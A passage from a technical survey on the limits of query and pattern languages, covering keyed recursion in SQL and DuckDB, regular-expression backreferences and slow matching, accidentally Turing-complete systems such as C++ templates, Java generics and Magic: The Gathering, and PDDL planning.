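Hirn and Grust blame the difficulty of writing recursive queries on the rules that guarantee a least fixed point. The recursive part of a query has to be monotonic, meaning that extra input rows may add rows to its output but never remove any. To ensure this, the standard bans `NOT EXISTS`, `EXCEPT`, grouping and aggregates such as `MIN` from the recursive part. The recursive part can read only the rows from the previous round, so query writers who need older results carry them along in arrays. These restrictions have encouraged many people to use an escape hatch, either writing the loop as a procedural function or moving it out of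 the database.

Hirn and Grust proposed dropping the requirement of monotonicity and defining SQL's recursive construct as a loop. In one of their variants, the query writer declares some columns to be a key, and a new row replaces any older row with the same key. The recursive part can read the whole table, including rows from much earlier rounds.

The main example finds the connected components of a graph, which are groups of nodes linked by paths. Each node starts with its own number and repeatedly takes the lowest number among its neighbours. The keyed table has at most one row per node. The ordinary recursive query first has to list which nodes can reach which others, because it cannot take a minimum inside the loop. On six real graphs, the keyed variant ran 9 to 278 times faster in a PostgreSQL prototype. On the largest graph, with 36,692 nodes, the result table shrank from 43 gigabytes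 to about 1 megabyte.

The keyed variant doesn't expand what SQL can compute, since SQL was already Turing-complete. But with it, recursion over existing values is no longer guaranteed to halt, because a query can replace A with B and then B with A forever.

DuckDB, an open-source database for data analysis, has since adopted the keyed variant. Bamberg and Grust (2025), in *USING KEY in Recursive CTEs*, describe its release in version 1.3, and Bamberg, Hirn and Grust (2025), in *How DuckDB is USING KEY to Unlock Recursive Query Performance*, present it as ready for production. In a search for the shortest paths between all pairs of people in a 184-person social network, the keyed query produced 744 rows and the ordinary one 352,906. With 424 people, the counts were 19,213 and 605,859,791. The two queries use different algorithms, so the syntax does not explain the whole gap, but the keyed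 query's better algorithm depends on looking up and replacing earlier results.

DuckDB 2.0 will bring back part of the old stopping rule. Until now, a keyed query kept running as long as it produced rows, even if those rows changed nothing. *How DuckDB Runs Recursive CTEs Faster* (Hirn, 2026) explains that in the new version, a keyed query with `UNION` will pass only new or changed rows to the next round. If node A is at distance 8 and the latest round produces distances of 9 and 5, only the 5 goes into the next round. The recursion stops when the table stops changing, which is again a fixed point, although a query is not guaranteed to reach one. On a large pathfinding benchmark, the change cut the running time from 19.3 to 2.9 seconds. As of August 2026, Hirn knew of no other database with this form of recursion.

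### Graph query languages face the same pressure

Graph databases store data as nodes and edges, and their query languages search for paths that match a pattern. The standards body ISO published SQL/PGQ, an extension of SQL for graphs, in 2023 and a separate language, GQL, in 2024. Both can find descendants easily because a pattern may repeat any number of times.

Users soon found another gap. In a graph where accounts are nodes and transfers are edges, a pattern can easily find a chain of transfers along which the account balances increase, because balances belong to nodes. Gheerbrant and colleagues proved that the core pattern language cannot find a chain in which the transfer times increase, because times belong to edges. They also proved that recursive SQL can express queries that their core version of GQL cannot. In the full languages, a query can work around the problem by listing all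 paths and subtracting those that break the rule. But the number of paths can grow exponentially, and when this was tested on graph databases, every query timed out beyond a few dozen nodes. Several companies on the standards committee had already begun to consider extensions.

Cypher, the query language of the graph database Neo4j, has acquired features of this kind. One of them, `reduce()`, goes through a list and updates a stored value at each item. *Cypher is Turing-Complete* (Halftermeyer, 2026) uses it to simulate a two-counter machine. The stored value holds the current instruction and both counters, and each list item triggers one instruction. Halftermeyer, who works at Neo4j, also gives a version in which the machine's instructions are edges in the graph and a halting run is a path through it. All three versions in the paper ran correctly on a four-instruction test program.

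A list is finite, so a single `reduce()` always halts, and Halftermeyer concedes that an unlimited run would need a loop outside the query to restart it. The paper's conclusion that no algorithm can decide whether a `reduce()` expression terminates therefore does not follow. The counters also limit the computation, because Neo4j's integers stop at $2^{63}-1$. If a counter holds $2^a 3^b 5^c$, as in the usual construction, $a$ is at most 62 and the stack it represents has at most six bits. Storing the stacks as lists would remove this second limit.

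With that repair, a single query could run any program for a number of steps chosen in advance, as with Turner's countdown. This is enough for any program whose running time can be bounded. The query is fully Turing-complete only when combined with the restarting loop.

### Procedures, functions and model calls

Codd's host-language functions have grown into stored procedures and user-defined functions, which let authors write general-purpose code and keep it in the database. Yugabyte's *The recursive CTE*, a page in its distributed database's documentation, explains `WITH RECURSIVE` by rewriting it as a loop in a stored procedure. Oracle also lets authors declare functions and procedures inside a query's `WITH` clause, according to Modern SQL's *with*.

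Analysis tools usually cannot analyze user-defined functions. *Proving Cypher Query Equivalence* (2025) presents GraphQE, a tool for proving that two Cypher queries always return the same result. GraphQE cannot model the behavior of user-defined functions or even of Cypher's built-in functions.

DuckDB has to be similarly cautious when it optimises recursion. Version 2.0 will prepare unchanging tables once and reuse them in every round, but only if it can establish that repeating the work would give the same result. Hirn lists the exceptions that DuckDB rebuilds in every round, including random samples without a fixed seed, operations with side effects and unknown operators from extensions. Rebuilding can add a lot of work. In a test query that followed links through a table of a million rows, the old engine scanned 19.7 billion rows and the new one scanned a million. Together with the other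 improvements, this reduced the running time from 4.05 seconds to 0.095.

The newest escape hatch is a call to a language model. Snowflake, Databricks and Google's BigQuery provide functions that send a prompt to a model from within a SQL query. Snowflake's `AI_FILTER`, for example, takes a question in plain English and returns true or false, so a query can keep only the reviews in which customers complain about late delivery. A tool can check the tables and joins around such a call, but it cannot prove which reviews the model will select. The model's output may also vary between runs, so the same query on the same data can return different rows.

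The effect on halting depends on what the function returns. Suppose the family query calls a model to decide whether each child is a doctor and follows only the doctors' branches. The model's answers can only exclude names, and the query adds each name at most once, so it halts as long as each call does. If the model instead writes new text in every round and the query feeds it back into the recursion, each round may add a new row, and the query may never halt.

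## Regular expressions: backreferences, slow matching and the return to linear time

Like relational algebra, regular expressions began as a notation with a precise limit on what it could express. The original notation, devised by the mathematician Stephen Kleene, has three ways to build a pattern. `ab` matches an a followed by a b, `a|b` matches either an a or a b, and `a*` matches any number of a's, including none. Patterns built in these ways describe exactly the sets of strings that finite automata can recognise.

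Programming languages have since added many features to regular expressions. Most are abbreviations, such as `a+` for `aa*`, or a full stop for any character. Backreferences, however, add expressive power, and to support them most languages adopted a matching method that can take exponential time.

### Two ways to match a pattern

In 1968, Ken Thompson published a fast matching method that turns the pattern into a nondeterministic automaton with roughly as many states as the pattern has characters. The method tracks all the states the automaton could be in, instead of choosing between possible moves, and updates this set after each character of the text. For a pattern of $m$ characters and a text of $n$ characters, this takes time proportional to $nm$.

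In *Details of the Cloudflare outage on July 2, 2019*, Graham-Cumming (2019) gives the example of matching the pattern `.*.*=.*` against the text `x=x`. In the pattern's automaton, states 1 and 2 are the two loops before the equals sign, state 3 is the loop after it, and state 4 accepts.

| Character read | Possible states |
|---|---|
| (start) | 1, 2 |
| x | 1, 2 |
| = | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| x | 1, 2, 3, 4 |

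The other method, backtracking, became popular through a library that Henry Spencer wrote in the 1980s. It follows one path at a time, and when a path fails, it returns to the last choice and tries the next option. On `x=x`, the first `.*` takes the whole text and leaves nothing for the equals sign, so the engine gives back one character at a time until the rest of the pattern fits. Graham-Cumming counted 23 steps for these three characters, 555 with twenty x's after the equals sign, and 5,353 when a semicolon was also added to the end of the pattern. On the longer text, Thompson's method would update its set 22 times, once per character.

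Thompson's method can ignore most of the paths because many are interchangeable. If two paths reach the same state at the same place in the text, whatever completes one also completes the other. *Linear Matching of JavaScript Regular Expressions* (Barrière and Pit-Claudel, 2024) calls this the uniform-futures property. It means the engine needs to keep only one of the two paths.

The pattern `(a*)*b` shows how much time this can save. A run of a's with no b can't match, but a backtracking engine tries every way of dividing the run between rounds of the outer loop. For 25 a's, there are $2^{24}$ ways, or about 16.8 million. *Adding linear-time lookbehinds to RE2*, a guide from EPFL, where Barrière and Pit-Claudel work, reports that a JavaScript engine took 350 milliseconds on 25 a's, 3.6 seconds on 30 and 37 seconds on 35, or about ten times longer for every five extra letters.

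### What a backreference adds

Parentheses in a modern regular expression capture the text they match, and a backreference such as `\1` matches another copy of the text captured by the first group. *Sound Regular Expression Semantics for Dynamic Symbolic Execution of JavaScript* (Loring, Mitchell and Kinder, 2019) gives the example `<(\w+)>.*?<\/\1>`, which finds an opening XML tag and a closing tag with the same name. Without the backreference, the pattern would have to list every possible name.

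No finite automaton can do this for names of any length. Consider `((a|b)*)\1`, which matches any string of a's and b's written twice. If $u$ and $v$ are different strings of the same length, an automaton must accept $uu$ and reject $vu$. Each of the $2^k$ strings of length $k$ therefore needs its own state, as with the rule about the 20th symbol from the end, but here $k$ has no limit. *Efficient Matching of Some Fundamental Regular Expressions with Backreferences* (Nogami and Terauchi, 2025) points out that a stack is not enough either. A stack returns symbols in reverse order, and the second copy needs them in the original order.

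Thompson's method fails with backreferences because paths are no longer interchangeable. Take the pattern `a*(a*)b\1`. After the engine reads `aaab`, the group may have captured anywhere from zero to three a's. If exactly two more a's follow, only the path that captured two can match the whole text. The engine would have to keep every path together with the text that path captured.

Alfred Aho proved that matching with backreferences is NP-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems whose solutions a program can check in polynomial time. A small example shows where the difficulty comes from. Suppose $p$, $q$ and $r$ are each true or false, and we want to satisfy two conditions: "$p$ or $q$ or not $r$", and "not $p$ or not $q$ or $r$". We can find out whether this is possible by matching the whole text `xxx;x,x,` against this pattern, in which `x?` means an optional x:

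```
(x?)(x?)(x?)x*;(\1|\2|\3x),(\1x|\2x|\3),
```

The first three groups stand for $p$, $q$ and $r$. Each captures an x for true or nothing for false, and `x*` matches any remaining x's. After the semicolon, each condition has to match a single x. The option `\1` matches one if $p$ is true, and `\3x` matches one if $r$ is false. The text therefore matches exactly when some choice of values satisfies both conditions. The same construction works for any number of variables and conditions. A matcher that was fast on every such pattern would also solve the satisfiability problem fast, and no polynomial-time algorithm for that problem is known.

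Backreferences also make patterns harder to analyse. According to Loring and colleagues, it is still easy to find a string that matches a single pattern if the pattern has no lookaheads (conditions on the text that follows). But no algorithm can always decide whether any string matches both of two patterns with backreferences. Loring and colleagues built a tool that finds bugs in JavaScript by using a solver to find inputs that take a program down each of its branches. Solver queries that involved captured groups took 5.53 seconds on average, compared with 0.15 seconds for all queries. The comparison is rough because most queries involved no pattern.

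### A slow pattern that detectors called safe

Since slow patterns can bring down a website, researchers have built tools to detect them. Most of these tools look for overlapping loops, as in `a*a*`. In a pattern without backreferences, only overlapping loops can make the number of paths grow faster than the length of the text.

*Regular Expression Denial of Service Induced by Backreferences* (Liu, Çakar and colleagues, 2026) showed that this test misses some patterns. Its example is `(a*)\1b`, which has only one loop. On a text of $n$ a's, the group captures all of them, then releases them one at a time. While the group holds more than half of the text, the backreference fails immediately because too few characters remain. When it holds $k$ characters, with $k$ at most $n/2$, the engine matches all $k$ against the text that follows, then fails because there is no b. Capturing the whole run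 takes $n$ steps, and the $n/2 - 1$ attempts that fail immediately take one step each. The comparisons take $1 + 2 + \dots + n/2$ steps, or $n^2/8 + n/4$, and a last attempt with an empty group takes one more.

The engine needs $n^2/8 + 7n/4$ steps in total, which is 126,750 for 1,000 a's and 503,500 for 2,000. The older detectors report no problem because the number of paths grows only linearly with $n$ and they treat every step as taking constant time. But a backreference can compare thousands of characters in one step. Liu and colleagues proved that a backreference can make the older estimate wrong only if its group can capture text of unlimited length and the backreference comes after or inside a loop.

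### Two outages without a backreference

Slow matching took the programming site Stack Overflow offline for 34 minutes in July 2016. ADTmag's *Malformed Stack Overflow Post Chokes Regex, Crashes Site* (2016) quotes the company's explanation. The site used a regular expression to remove white space from the start and end of lines, and someone had submitted a post with about 20,000 white-space characters in the middle of a line. The engine started at the first of them, read to the last, failed to match because the line did not end there, and began again from the second, making about 200 million checks in total. The post was on the home page, which the load balancer used to check the servers' health, so the load balancer took them out of service. The developers replaced the regular expression with an ordinary substring function.

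Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many other websites, had a 27-minute outage on 2 July 2019. An engineer had added a firewall rule whose pattern contained, in effect, the earlier example `.*.*=.*`. Matching it used up the processor capacity of Cloudflare's servers worldwide. Graham-Cumming lists the pattern as one of eleven causes. The others include the accidental removal, weeks earlier, of a safeguard against excessive processor use, tests that did not measure processor time, and a procedure that allowed the rule to go to every server at once. Afterwards, staff inspected all 3,868 rules by hand and planned to move to an engine with guaranteed running times.

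*SoK* (Bhuiyan, Çakar and colleagues, 2024), a survey of research on the problem, notes that neither outage was an attack. Neither pattern contained a backreference, and Thompson's method could have run both in linear time. Both companies suffered the slow matching of a backtracking engine without using the features that were its main advantage. Besides backreferences, other features are also easy to add to such an engine, and backtracking is fast enough on most patterns and texts.

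### How often people use backreferences

Loring and colleagues scanned 415,487 packages from NPM, the main repository of JavaScript code. About 35% of the packages contained a regular expression and 3.8% contained a backreference. The scan covered only patterns written out in the source code, so it missed any that programs build at run time. Barrière and Pit-Claudel measured the percentage of patterns from code repositories and websites that contained lookarounds, which are conditions on the text before or after a given point. Their parser rejected patterns with backreferences, so the percentage covers only the remaining patterns. Liu and colleagues examined the rules of Snort, a system that searches network traffic for signs of known attacks.

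| Feature | Collection | Patterns with the feature | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backreferences | NPM, unique patterns | 2,437 of 305,691 | 0.80% |
| Backreferences | Snort rules | 288 of 11,385 | 2.5% |
| Lookarounds | Repositories and websites | 79,754 of 1,536,196 | 5.19% |

Liu and colleagues could test 278 of the 288 Snort patterns and found 45 previously unknown vulnerabilities. In 15 of these, the backreference was the only cause, so detectors that look for overlapping loops cannot find them. The other 30 also had overlapping loops. The effects of the two problems can multiply, making the running time grow with the cube of the text's length. In two demonstrations, Snort spent 0.6 to 1.2 seconds on a single packet, when it normally has microseconds to process one.

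Limiting the number of matching steps does not fully solve the problem. Snort's matching library, PCRE, abandons a match when it reaches such a limit, and Snort then skips the rule. Liu and colleagues showed that an attacker can use up the limit with one part of a packet so that Snort never applies the rule to the harmful part. A lower limit would make this attack easier. They demonstrated the attack against two rules and reported their findings to Snort's developers.

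### Engines that refuse backreferences

Google's RE2 library, released in 2010, went back to Thompson's approach. Its developers declared that "Safety is RE2's raison d'être" (quoted in Nogami and Terauchi). RE2 rejects any pattern that contains a backreference or a lookaround, which lets it guarantee a running time proportional to the length of the text. Google Sheets can therefore safely run patterns that its users write.

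Rust and Go made the same choice for their standard engines. Languages that already supported backreferences could not remove them without breaking existing programs, so several added protection alongside the old engine. Bhuiyan and colleagues compared nine languages:

| Language | Protection against slow matching | On by default |
|---|---|---|
| Rust, Go | Thompson-style engine | yes |
| Ruby | record of attempts already made (2022) | yes |
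| Java | limited caching (2016) | yes |
| PHP, Perl | limits on the number of steps | yes |
| C# (.NET) | time limit (2012), non-backtracking engine (2022) | no |
| JavaScript (Node.js) | second, Thompson-style engine (2020) | no |
| Python | none | |

Ruby still backtracks, but it records each combination of state and text position it has tried and skips repeats. This relies on the uniform-futures property, so Ruby turns off the record-keeping for patterns with backreferences and offers a time limit instead. The second JavaScript engine belongs to V8, which runs JavaScript in Chrome and Node.js. It has 1,558 lines of code, about a tenth as many as the original engine, which still handles any pattern the new one cannot. This arrangement restricts individual patterns rather than the language, so users can still write backreferences and can have a guarantee of linear-time matching for patterns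 without them.

These engines guarantee time linear in the length of the text, but a short pattern can still produce a very large automaton. V8's second engine used to rewrite `e+` as `ee*`. Each nested plus doubled the size of the pattern, so twenty of them would have produced about a million copies of the innermost part. Barrière and Pit-Claudel found a way to avoid the copying in most cases. The guarantee also covers only a search for one match. *RE#* (Varatalu, Veanes and Ernits, 2024) points out that finding every match can still take quadratic time in these engines.

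### Winning back lookarounds

RE2 excluded lookarounds as well as backreferences because people believed that both required backtracking. A lookahead, written `(?=...)`, checks that the text after the current position matches a pattern, and a lookbehind, `(?<=...)`, checks the text before it. Neither consumes any characters. People often use lookaheads to check passwords, for example with one that requires a capital letter somewhere in the password and another that requires a digit.

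Lookaheads that require a match can make a pattern much shorter, but unlike backreferences, they do not let patterns describe any new sets of strings. Without them, the password pattern has to list every order in which the required characters might appear, so its length grows factorially with the number of requirements.

Barrière and Pit-Claudel found a way to match lookarounds in linear time. Whether a lookaround holds at a given position does not depend on how the rest of the pattern reached that position, so the engine can work out all the answers in advance. It stores them in a table with one row for each lookaround and one column for each position in the text.

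1. For each lookbehind, the engine runs the pattern inside it forwards through the text and marks every position where a match ends. For each lookahead, it reverses the pattern and runs it backwards from the end of the text. If one lookaround contains another, the engine fills in the inner one first.
2. The engine runs the main pattern with Thompson's method. When a path comes to a lookaround, the engine looks up the answer in the table and drops the path if the condition does not hold.
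3. If the pattern captures text inside a lookaround, the engine runs that lookaround once more, from the position where the successful path used it.

Each step takes time proportional to the length of the pattern times the length of the text. The third step relies on a JavaScript-specific rule that clears the captured groups inside a loop at the start of each iteration, so only the last use of a lookaround matters.

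In the text `abbaba`, for example, the lookbehind `(?<=ab)` has this row:

| Letters read | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last letter | | a | b | b | a | b | a |
| Condition holds | no | no | yes | no | no | yes | no |

`(?<=ab)a` matches wherever a position marked "yes" is followed by an a. Position 2 is followed by a b, so the only match is the final a.

Lookbehinds that capture nothing do not need the full table. They depend only on text that the engine has already read, so the engine can run their automata alongside the main one and remember only the last position where each condition held. The EPFL guide adds only this version to a separate copy of RE2, not Google's own, in a patch of 275 new lines. The patch forces RE2 to use its general simulation instead of faster methods that work for some patterns. V8's developers have accepted the same algorithm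 into their second engine.

RE#, built by Varatalu and colleagues, extends .NET's non-backtracking engine with lookarounds, intersection (text that matches both of two patterns) and complement (text that does not match a pattern). It uses a method Janusz Brzozowski published in 1964. After each character, the engine replaces the pattern with its derivative, the pattern that the rest of the text has to match. For example, the derivative of `ab*c` after an a is `b*c`. For an intersection, the engine takes the derivative of both parts, and for a complement, that of the pattern inside. On a standard set of benchmarks, RE# was 71% faster than Rust's engine, the next fastest, so the extra features did not slow down ordinary patterns. But intersections can make the equivalent automaton exponentially larger than the pattern, so here too matching time is guaranteed to be linear only in the length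 of the text.

### What remains hard

Nobody has found a comparable method for backreferences. The obvious way to extend Thompson's method is to track the start and end of each captured group along with the state. One group can begin and end in about $n^2$ ways, so $k$ groups multiply the work by $n^{2k}$. This gives a bound of $n^{2k+1}m$, the best known for patterns in general. The bound is polynomial for any fixed number of groups but of little practical use, because even one group gives a factor of $n^3$, which is a trillion for a text of 10,000 characters.

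Nogami and Terauchi improved the bound for the simplest patterns with backreferences, which capture one group and refer to it once. This form accounted for 1,659 (57%) of 2,909 patterns with backreferences from JavaScript and Python packages. If we knew which text the group captured, we could substitute it into the pattern and use Thompson's method. There are about $n^2$ candidates, so testing each one separately would bring the time back to $n^3$. But only text that occurs at least twice can match, and many of the repeated strings can be checked together. In `mississimiss`, for example, every "mi" is part of a "miss", so one pass can test "m", "mi", "mis" and "miss". A text of $n$ characters has fewer than $n$ such sets of candidates, which reduces the total time to $n^2m^2$.

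This greatly improves the worst case, because a backtracking engine can take exponential time on patterns of this form. But the running time is still quadratic, no better than backtracking on `(a*)\1b`. The new algorithm does not cover patterns with more groups, and the general bound for three groups is $n^7m$.

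## Systems that became Turing-complete by accident, from 1994

C++ templates, Java's type system and the card game Magic: The Gathering became Turing-complete by accident. Their designers added features for other purposes, and people later found that these features could be combined into a general-purpose computer.

### How to prove that a system is Turing-complete

The usual way to prove that a system is Turing-complete is to show that it can simulate a simple machine already proved universal. The system needs somewhere to store the machine's state, a way to choose the next step based on that state, and a way to keep taking steps. Two-counter machines, cyclic tag systems and Rule 110 are common choices.

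Rule 110 works on an endless row of cells, each holding 0 or 1, and updates all of them at once. Cook (2009), in *A Concrete View of Rule 110 Computation*, describes the update in two parts. A 0 becomes a 1 if the cell to its right is a 1, and a 1 becomes a 0 if both its neighbours are 1s. A single 1 develops like this:

```
0 0 0 0 0 1
0 0 0 0 1 1
0 0 0 1 1 1
0 0 1 1 0 1
0 1 1 1 1 1
1 1 0 0 0 1
```

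Cook had already proved that Rule 110 can simulate any Turing machine. The simulation needs an infinite starting row, with a repeating pattern on each side of a central pattern. Researchers first thought the simulation would take exponentially longer than the original program, but Turlough Neary and Damien Woods later showed that polynomial time is enough.

Rule 110 is universal, so any system that can run it is universal too. *A repeating sequence of simple rules creates a universal computer* (2026) gives an example in which three simpler rules alternate along the row, each governing every third cell. If the block 100 stands for a 0 and 000 stands for a 1, three updates of this mixture have the same effect as one update of Rule 110. A cell and its two neighbours have eight possible combinations of values, so checking those eight completes the proof.

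### C++ templates

A C++ template is a pattern from which the compiler generates code for particular types. A programmer can write one template for lists and use it for lists of numbers and lists of names. At a 1994 meeting of the C++ standards committee, Erwin Unruh presented a program that made the compiler calculate the prime numbers up to 30 and print them in its error messages. According to Modernes C++'s *Template Metaprogramming*, the program is no longer valid C++.

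Veldhuizen (2003), in *C++ Templates are Turing Complete*, sketched a proof that templates can carry out any computation. The construction stores a Turing machine's tape as a nested type, so that `Pair<A, Pair<Blank, Pair<A, Nil>>>` is a tape with an A, a blank and another A. Types can nest to any depth, which makes the tape as long as necessary. A template can also have a separate definition for particular arguments, and this provides the conditional. In simplified form, one of the machine's rules looks like this:

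```cpp
template<> struct Rule<Q0, A> {
    typedef Q1 next;
    typedef Blank write;
};
```

If the machine is in state Q0 and reads an A, it writes a blank and goes to state Q1. Steps repeat because the template for each configuration refers to the template for the next, so the compiler has to generate them in turn. Veldhuizen deliberately left out a definition that the halting configuration needs, so the compiler stops there with an error and lists the templates that led to it. This list is a complete record of the run in reverse order.

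The proof assumes that templates can nest without limit, but the C++ standard allows compilers to set one. The standard originally recommended support for at least 17 levels, and the C++ reference page *Template Metaprogramming* now gives the figure as 1,024. A limit ensures that compilation ends, but it may still take far too long. Veldhuizen wrote a short program that stays within 17 levels but would require the compiler to generate more than 100 billion templates, because each template refers to five more at the next level.

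### Java generics

Java's generics, such as `List<Integer>` for a list of integers, look similar to C++ templates. Before a program runs, Java's type checker has to decide whether one type is a subtype of another, meaning that the program may use the first in place of the second. Grigore (2016) proved in *Java Generics are Turing Complete* that no algorithm can decide this for all Java class definitions.

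The proof depends on a feature called wildcards. The type `List<? super Integer>` covers lists of integers and lists of any broader type, such as `Number`. A method that adds an integer to a list can use this type to accept any of these lists. The wildcard reverses the subtype relation. `Integer` is a subtype of `Number`, so `List<? super Number>` is a subtype of `List<? super Integer>`.

To compare two deeply nested types, the checker compares their outermost layers, removes them, swaps the two sides and continues with the rest. A class can inherit from a more deeply nested type, so a step may also add layers. Grigore wrote the two types end to end, with the first one reversed, so that their outermost layers meet in the middle. The meeting point acts as the head of a Turing machine, and the layers on either side are its tape. The head moves back and forth as the checker removes layers from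 one side and adds them to the other. Special classes at the ends turn the head around and lengthen the tape when necessary. The subtype check succeeds if and only if the simulated machine halts.

Because Java's type system is Turing-complete, any type checker for Java must either run forever or give a wrong answer on some program. The programs people write may still be easy to check. Grigore also wrote a compiler that turns programs in a small language into Java types, and used it on a program that tests whether a string of a's, b's, c's and d's has matching numbers of letters. The resulting Java code was over a gigabyte, too big for the Java compiler to process in reasonable time. Using a hand-made Turing machine instead reduced the code to a few megabytes, and the Java compiler could then check strings of up to ten letters in minutes.

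Grigore called the theorem "primarily of theoretical interest", but warned that if a future version of Java compared generic types at run time, an attacker might be able to make the comparison run forever.

*Software is infrastructure* (2025) makes a similar point about undecidability in general. Type systems reject some harmless programs but are still useful, and halting is decidable for some languages that are expressive enough to write device drivers in. Turing-completeness also does not indicate whether a particular program is correct. *Weird Machines in Transport Layer Security* (2026) describes two Turing-complete server programs, one that enforces its security policy and one that leaks secret data.

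### Magic: The Gathering

In the card game Magic: The Gathering, two players build decks from more than 20,000 different cards and fight each other with creatures and spells. Churchill, Biderman and Herrick (2019) built a universal Turing machine inside the game, using Yurii Rogozhin's design with two states and 18 symbols.

The tape consists of creature tokens. Tokens have no position in the game, so each token's strength represents its distance from the machine's head. A token of strength 2/2 is under the head, 3/3 tokens are one cell away, and so on. Green tokens are to the left of the head and white ones to the right. The kind of creature represents the symbol, so an Aetherborn is symbol 1 and a Sliver is symbol 18.

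For the conditional, Churchill and colleagues used cards such as Rotlung Reanimator, which creates a Zombie whenever a Cleric dies. Other cards can change the words on it, and 36 altered cards encode the machine's rules. One of them creates a white 2/2 Sliver whenever an Aetherborn dies. If an Aetherborn is under the head, the machine carries out this rule in three steps:

1. The first player, Alice, has to cast a spell that weakens every creature by 2/2 for one turn. The Aetherborn dies, and a white Sliver replaces it.
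2. Alice's next spell strengthens every token of the Sliver's colour by 2/2.
3. A later spell weakens every token by 1/1. The Sliver is now 3/3, and the nearest green token has gone from 3/3 to 2/2. The head has therefore moved one cell to the left.

In the 2019 Turing machine built from Magic: The Gathering cards, one card forces Alice to cast the spell in her hand each turn, and another returns it to the bottom of her deck, so the cycle repeats. Alice wins if the machine halts, and the game is a draw if it never does. Every move is compulsory, whereas in Churchill's 2012 version a player could stop the computation by declining an optional effect. No algorithm can always predict the outcome, even when neither player has any decisions left.

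The deck is legal in tournaments, and with the right cards a player could set up the machine on the first turn. Churchill and colleagues concede that the players might run out of table space and that moving the tokens by hand could break the rules against slow play.

A similar but weaker result holds for Riftbound, a card game released in 2025. In *Riftbound is Turing Complete*, Dalaklis and Fields (2026) fitted a universal machine into a single turn, but one player has to choose to carry out its steps, and the opponent is assumed not to interfere. They also had to limit which strategies count. Otherwise a player could run any program outside the game and concede if it halted, which would make almost every game undecidable.

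### Web pages that need someone to click

The same problem arose with CSS, the language that controls the appearance of web pages. In early 2011 Eli Fox-Epstein demonstrated a page that ran Rule 110 with checkboxes as cells. The style sheet hides some elements depending on the state of others, and the Tab key skips hidden elements. The cells update as a person repeats a fixed sequence of clicks and key presses.

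Eli and Jonas explain in *CSS3 proven to be turing complete* that the first version needed a longer style sheet for a wider row, so any given style sheet could handle only a limited number of cells. They replaced it with a version that works for any width, provided the page can keep growing. Fox-Epstein's code repository, *Stupid Machines*, now labels the original "not a valid proof". According to the blog post *Duty calls*, the original had been a quick experiment before a talk, but other people kept citing it as a proof.

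Even in the revised version, the user provides the repetition. Clement Cherlin objects in *CSS is Turing Complete* that by this standard a pencil and paper would be Turing-complete too. Cherlin built a Turing machine in HTML and CSS that only requires the user to place the mouse pointer at the start. Animations then move parts of the page under the pointer, which triggers each change. But David Eppstein, a computer scientist who posts as 11011110 (2026), noted that the tape still has a fixed length, so halting is decidable.

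In February 2026, Rebane's *x86CSS* presented a CSS emulator of Intel's 8086 processor that runs compiled C programs without any clicks from the user. It relies on recent additions to CSS, including custom functions and an explicit conditional, `if()`. By default the processor has 1,536 bytes of memory. Halting is again decidable in theory for a program that takes no input, but the memory alone has $2^{12{,}288}$ possible contents. Whether halting is decidable therefore makes little practical difference here, as in Java, where it is undecidable.

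### A check for new features

These constructions all need unbounded storage, a conditional and repetition. A designer considering a new feature can check which of the three the language already has and whether the feature would supply the rest.

The GNU version of `find`, the Unix command that searches for files, became Turing-complete through an option that looks like a minor convenience. The command could already write to files and test conditions. In 2022, version 4.9.0 added an option to read the list of places to search from a file. *Turing Completeness of GNU find* (Oka 2026) showed that a command can add an entry to this list each time it reads one, so that it never reaches the end. The length of a file can serve as a counter, and a missing file counts as zero. Oka used these features to simulate a two-counter machine with `find` alone, although disk space limits any real run. Someone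 who assessed the new option separately from the command's ability to write files would probably not notice the loop.

Removing one of the three parts can restore decidability. The designers of C# and Scala limited storage by rejecting certain patterns of inheritance. Grigore explains that this roughly amounts to bounding the tape in the Java construction. With a bounded tape, it is decidable whether the simulated machine halts. Scala's type checking is still undecidable for other reasons.

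In one version of UNO, removing the conditional is enough to let an algorithm decide whether the game can end. Kuptsov and Khaziev (2026), in *Turing Completeness of Greedy UNO with an Ultimately Periodic Infinite Deck*, studied the game with an endless, repeating draw pile. The number of cards of one type in a player's hand acts as a counter. If players must play a matching card whenever they have one, drawing from the pile shows that they have none. This provides a test for zero, and no algorithm can decide whether every such game ends. The official rules let players draw even if they hold a matching card, so drawing no longer provides that test. An algorithm can then decide whether any sequence of legal moves ends the game, although hands can still grow without limit and the pile still repeats.

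The check cannot replace a proof. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) notes that it is undecidable whether a cellular automaton is universal in the same sense as Rule 110. A language can also have all three parts but no way to combine them.

The check also assumes that the software works as designed. JBIG2, an image format from the late 1990s for black-and-white scans, seems to pass the check because its drawing commands run once, in order, on a page of fixed size. To save space, the format stores one copy of a repeated letter and corrects small differences with logical operations such as AND and XOR. Beer and Groß (2021), of Google's security team Project Zero, analysed an attack on iPhones that exploited a memory bug in the software that reads these images. The bug let the same operations change parts of the phone's memory outside the page. The attackers combined more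 than 70,000 commands into the logic gates of a small computer. The format's designers had little reason to foresee this, because the operations were harmless within the page and the format had no scripts or loops.

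## Planning and game description languages: numbers, time and external code, from 1998

A planner is a program that looks for a sequence of actions leading from a given situation to a goal. In 1998 Drew McDermott and colleagues created the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL) for the first International Planning Competition, so that different planners could attempt the same problems. In PDDL, a warehouse robot's action of picking up a crate looks like this:

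```lisp
(:action pick
  :parameters (?r - robot ?c - crate ?p - place)
  :precondition (and (at ?r ?p) (at ?c ?p) (empty ?r))
  :effect (and (holding ?r ?c)
               (not (at ?c ?p)) (not (empty ?r))))
```

The parameters stand for objects. The preconditions are facts that must be true before the action, and the effects are facts that the action makes true, or false if they are marked with `not`. A separate problem file lists the objects, the initial facts and the goal.

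With one robot, three crates and four places, there are 20 possible facts: four for the robot's position, twelve for the crates' positions, three for which crate the robot is holding and one for whether it is holding nothing. These facts can be combined in at most $2^{20}$ ways, or about a million. A planner can search all of them, so it is decidable whether a plan exists.

Tom Bylander proved in 1994 that this problem is PSPACE-complete. Polynomial memory is enough because a program can search for a plan by repeatedly splitting it in half. With $n$ facts, if a plan exists, there is one with fewer than $2^n$ actions. The program tries every possible halfway state and checks each half in turn, splitting it again in the same way. After $n$ splits only single actions remain, so the program never stores more than about $n$ states at once, though it may still take exponential time.

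### Numbers, durations and continuous change

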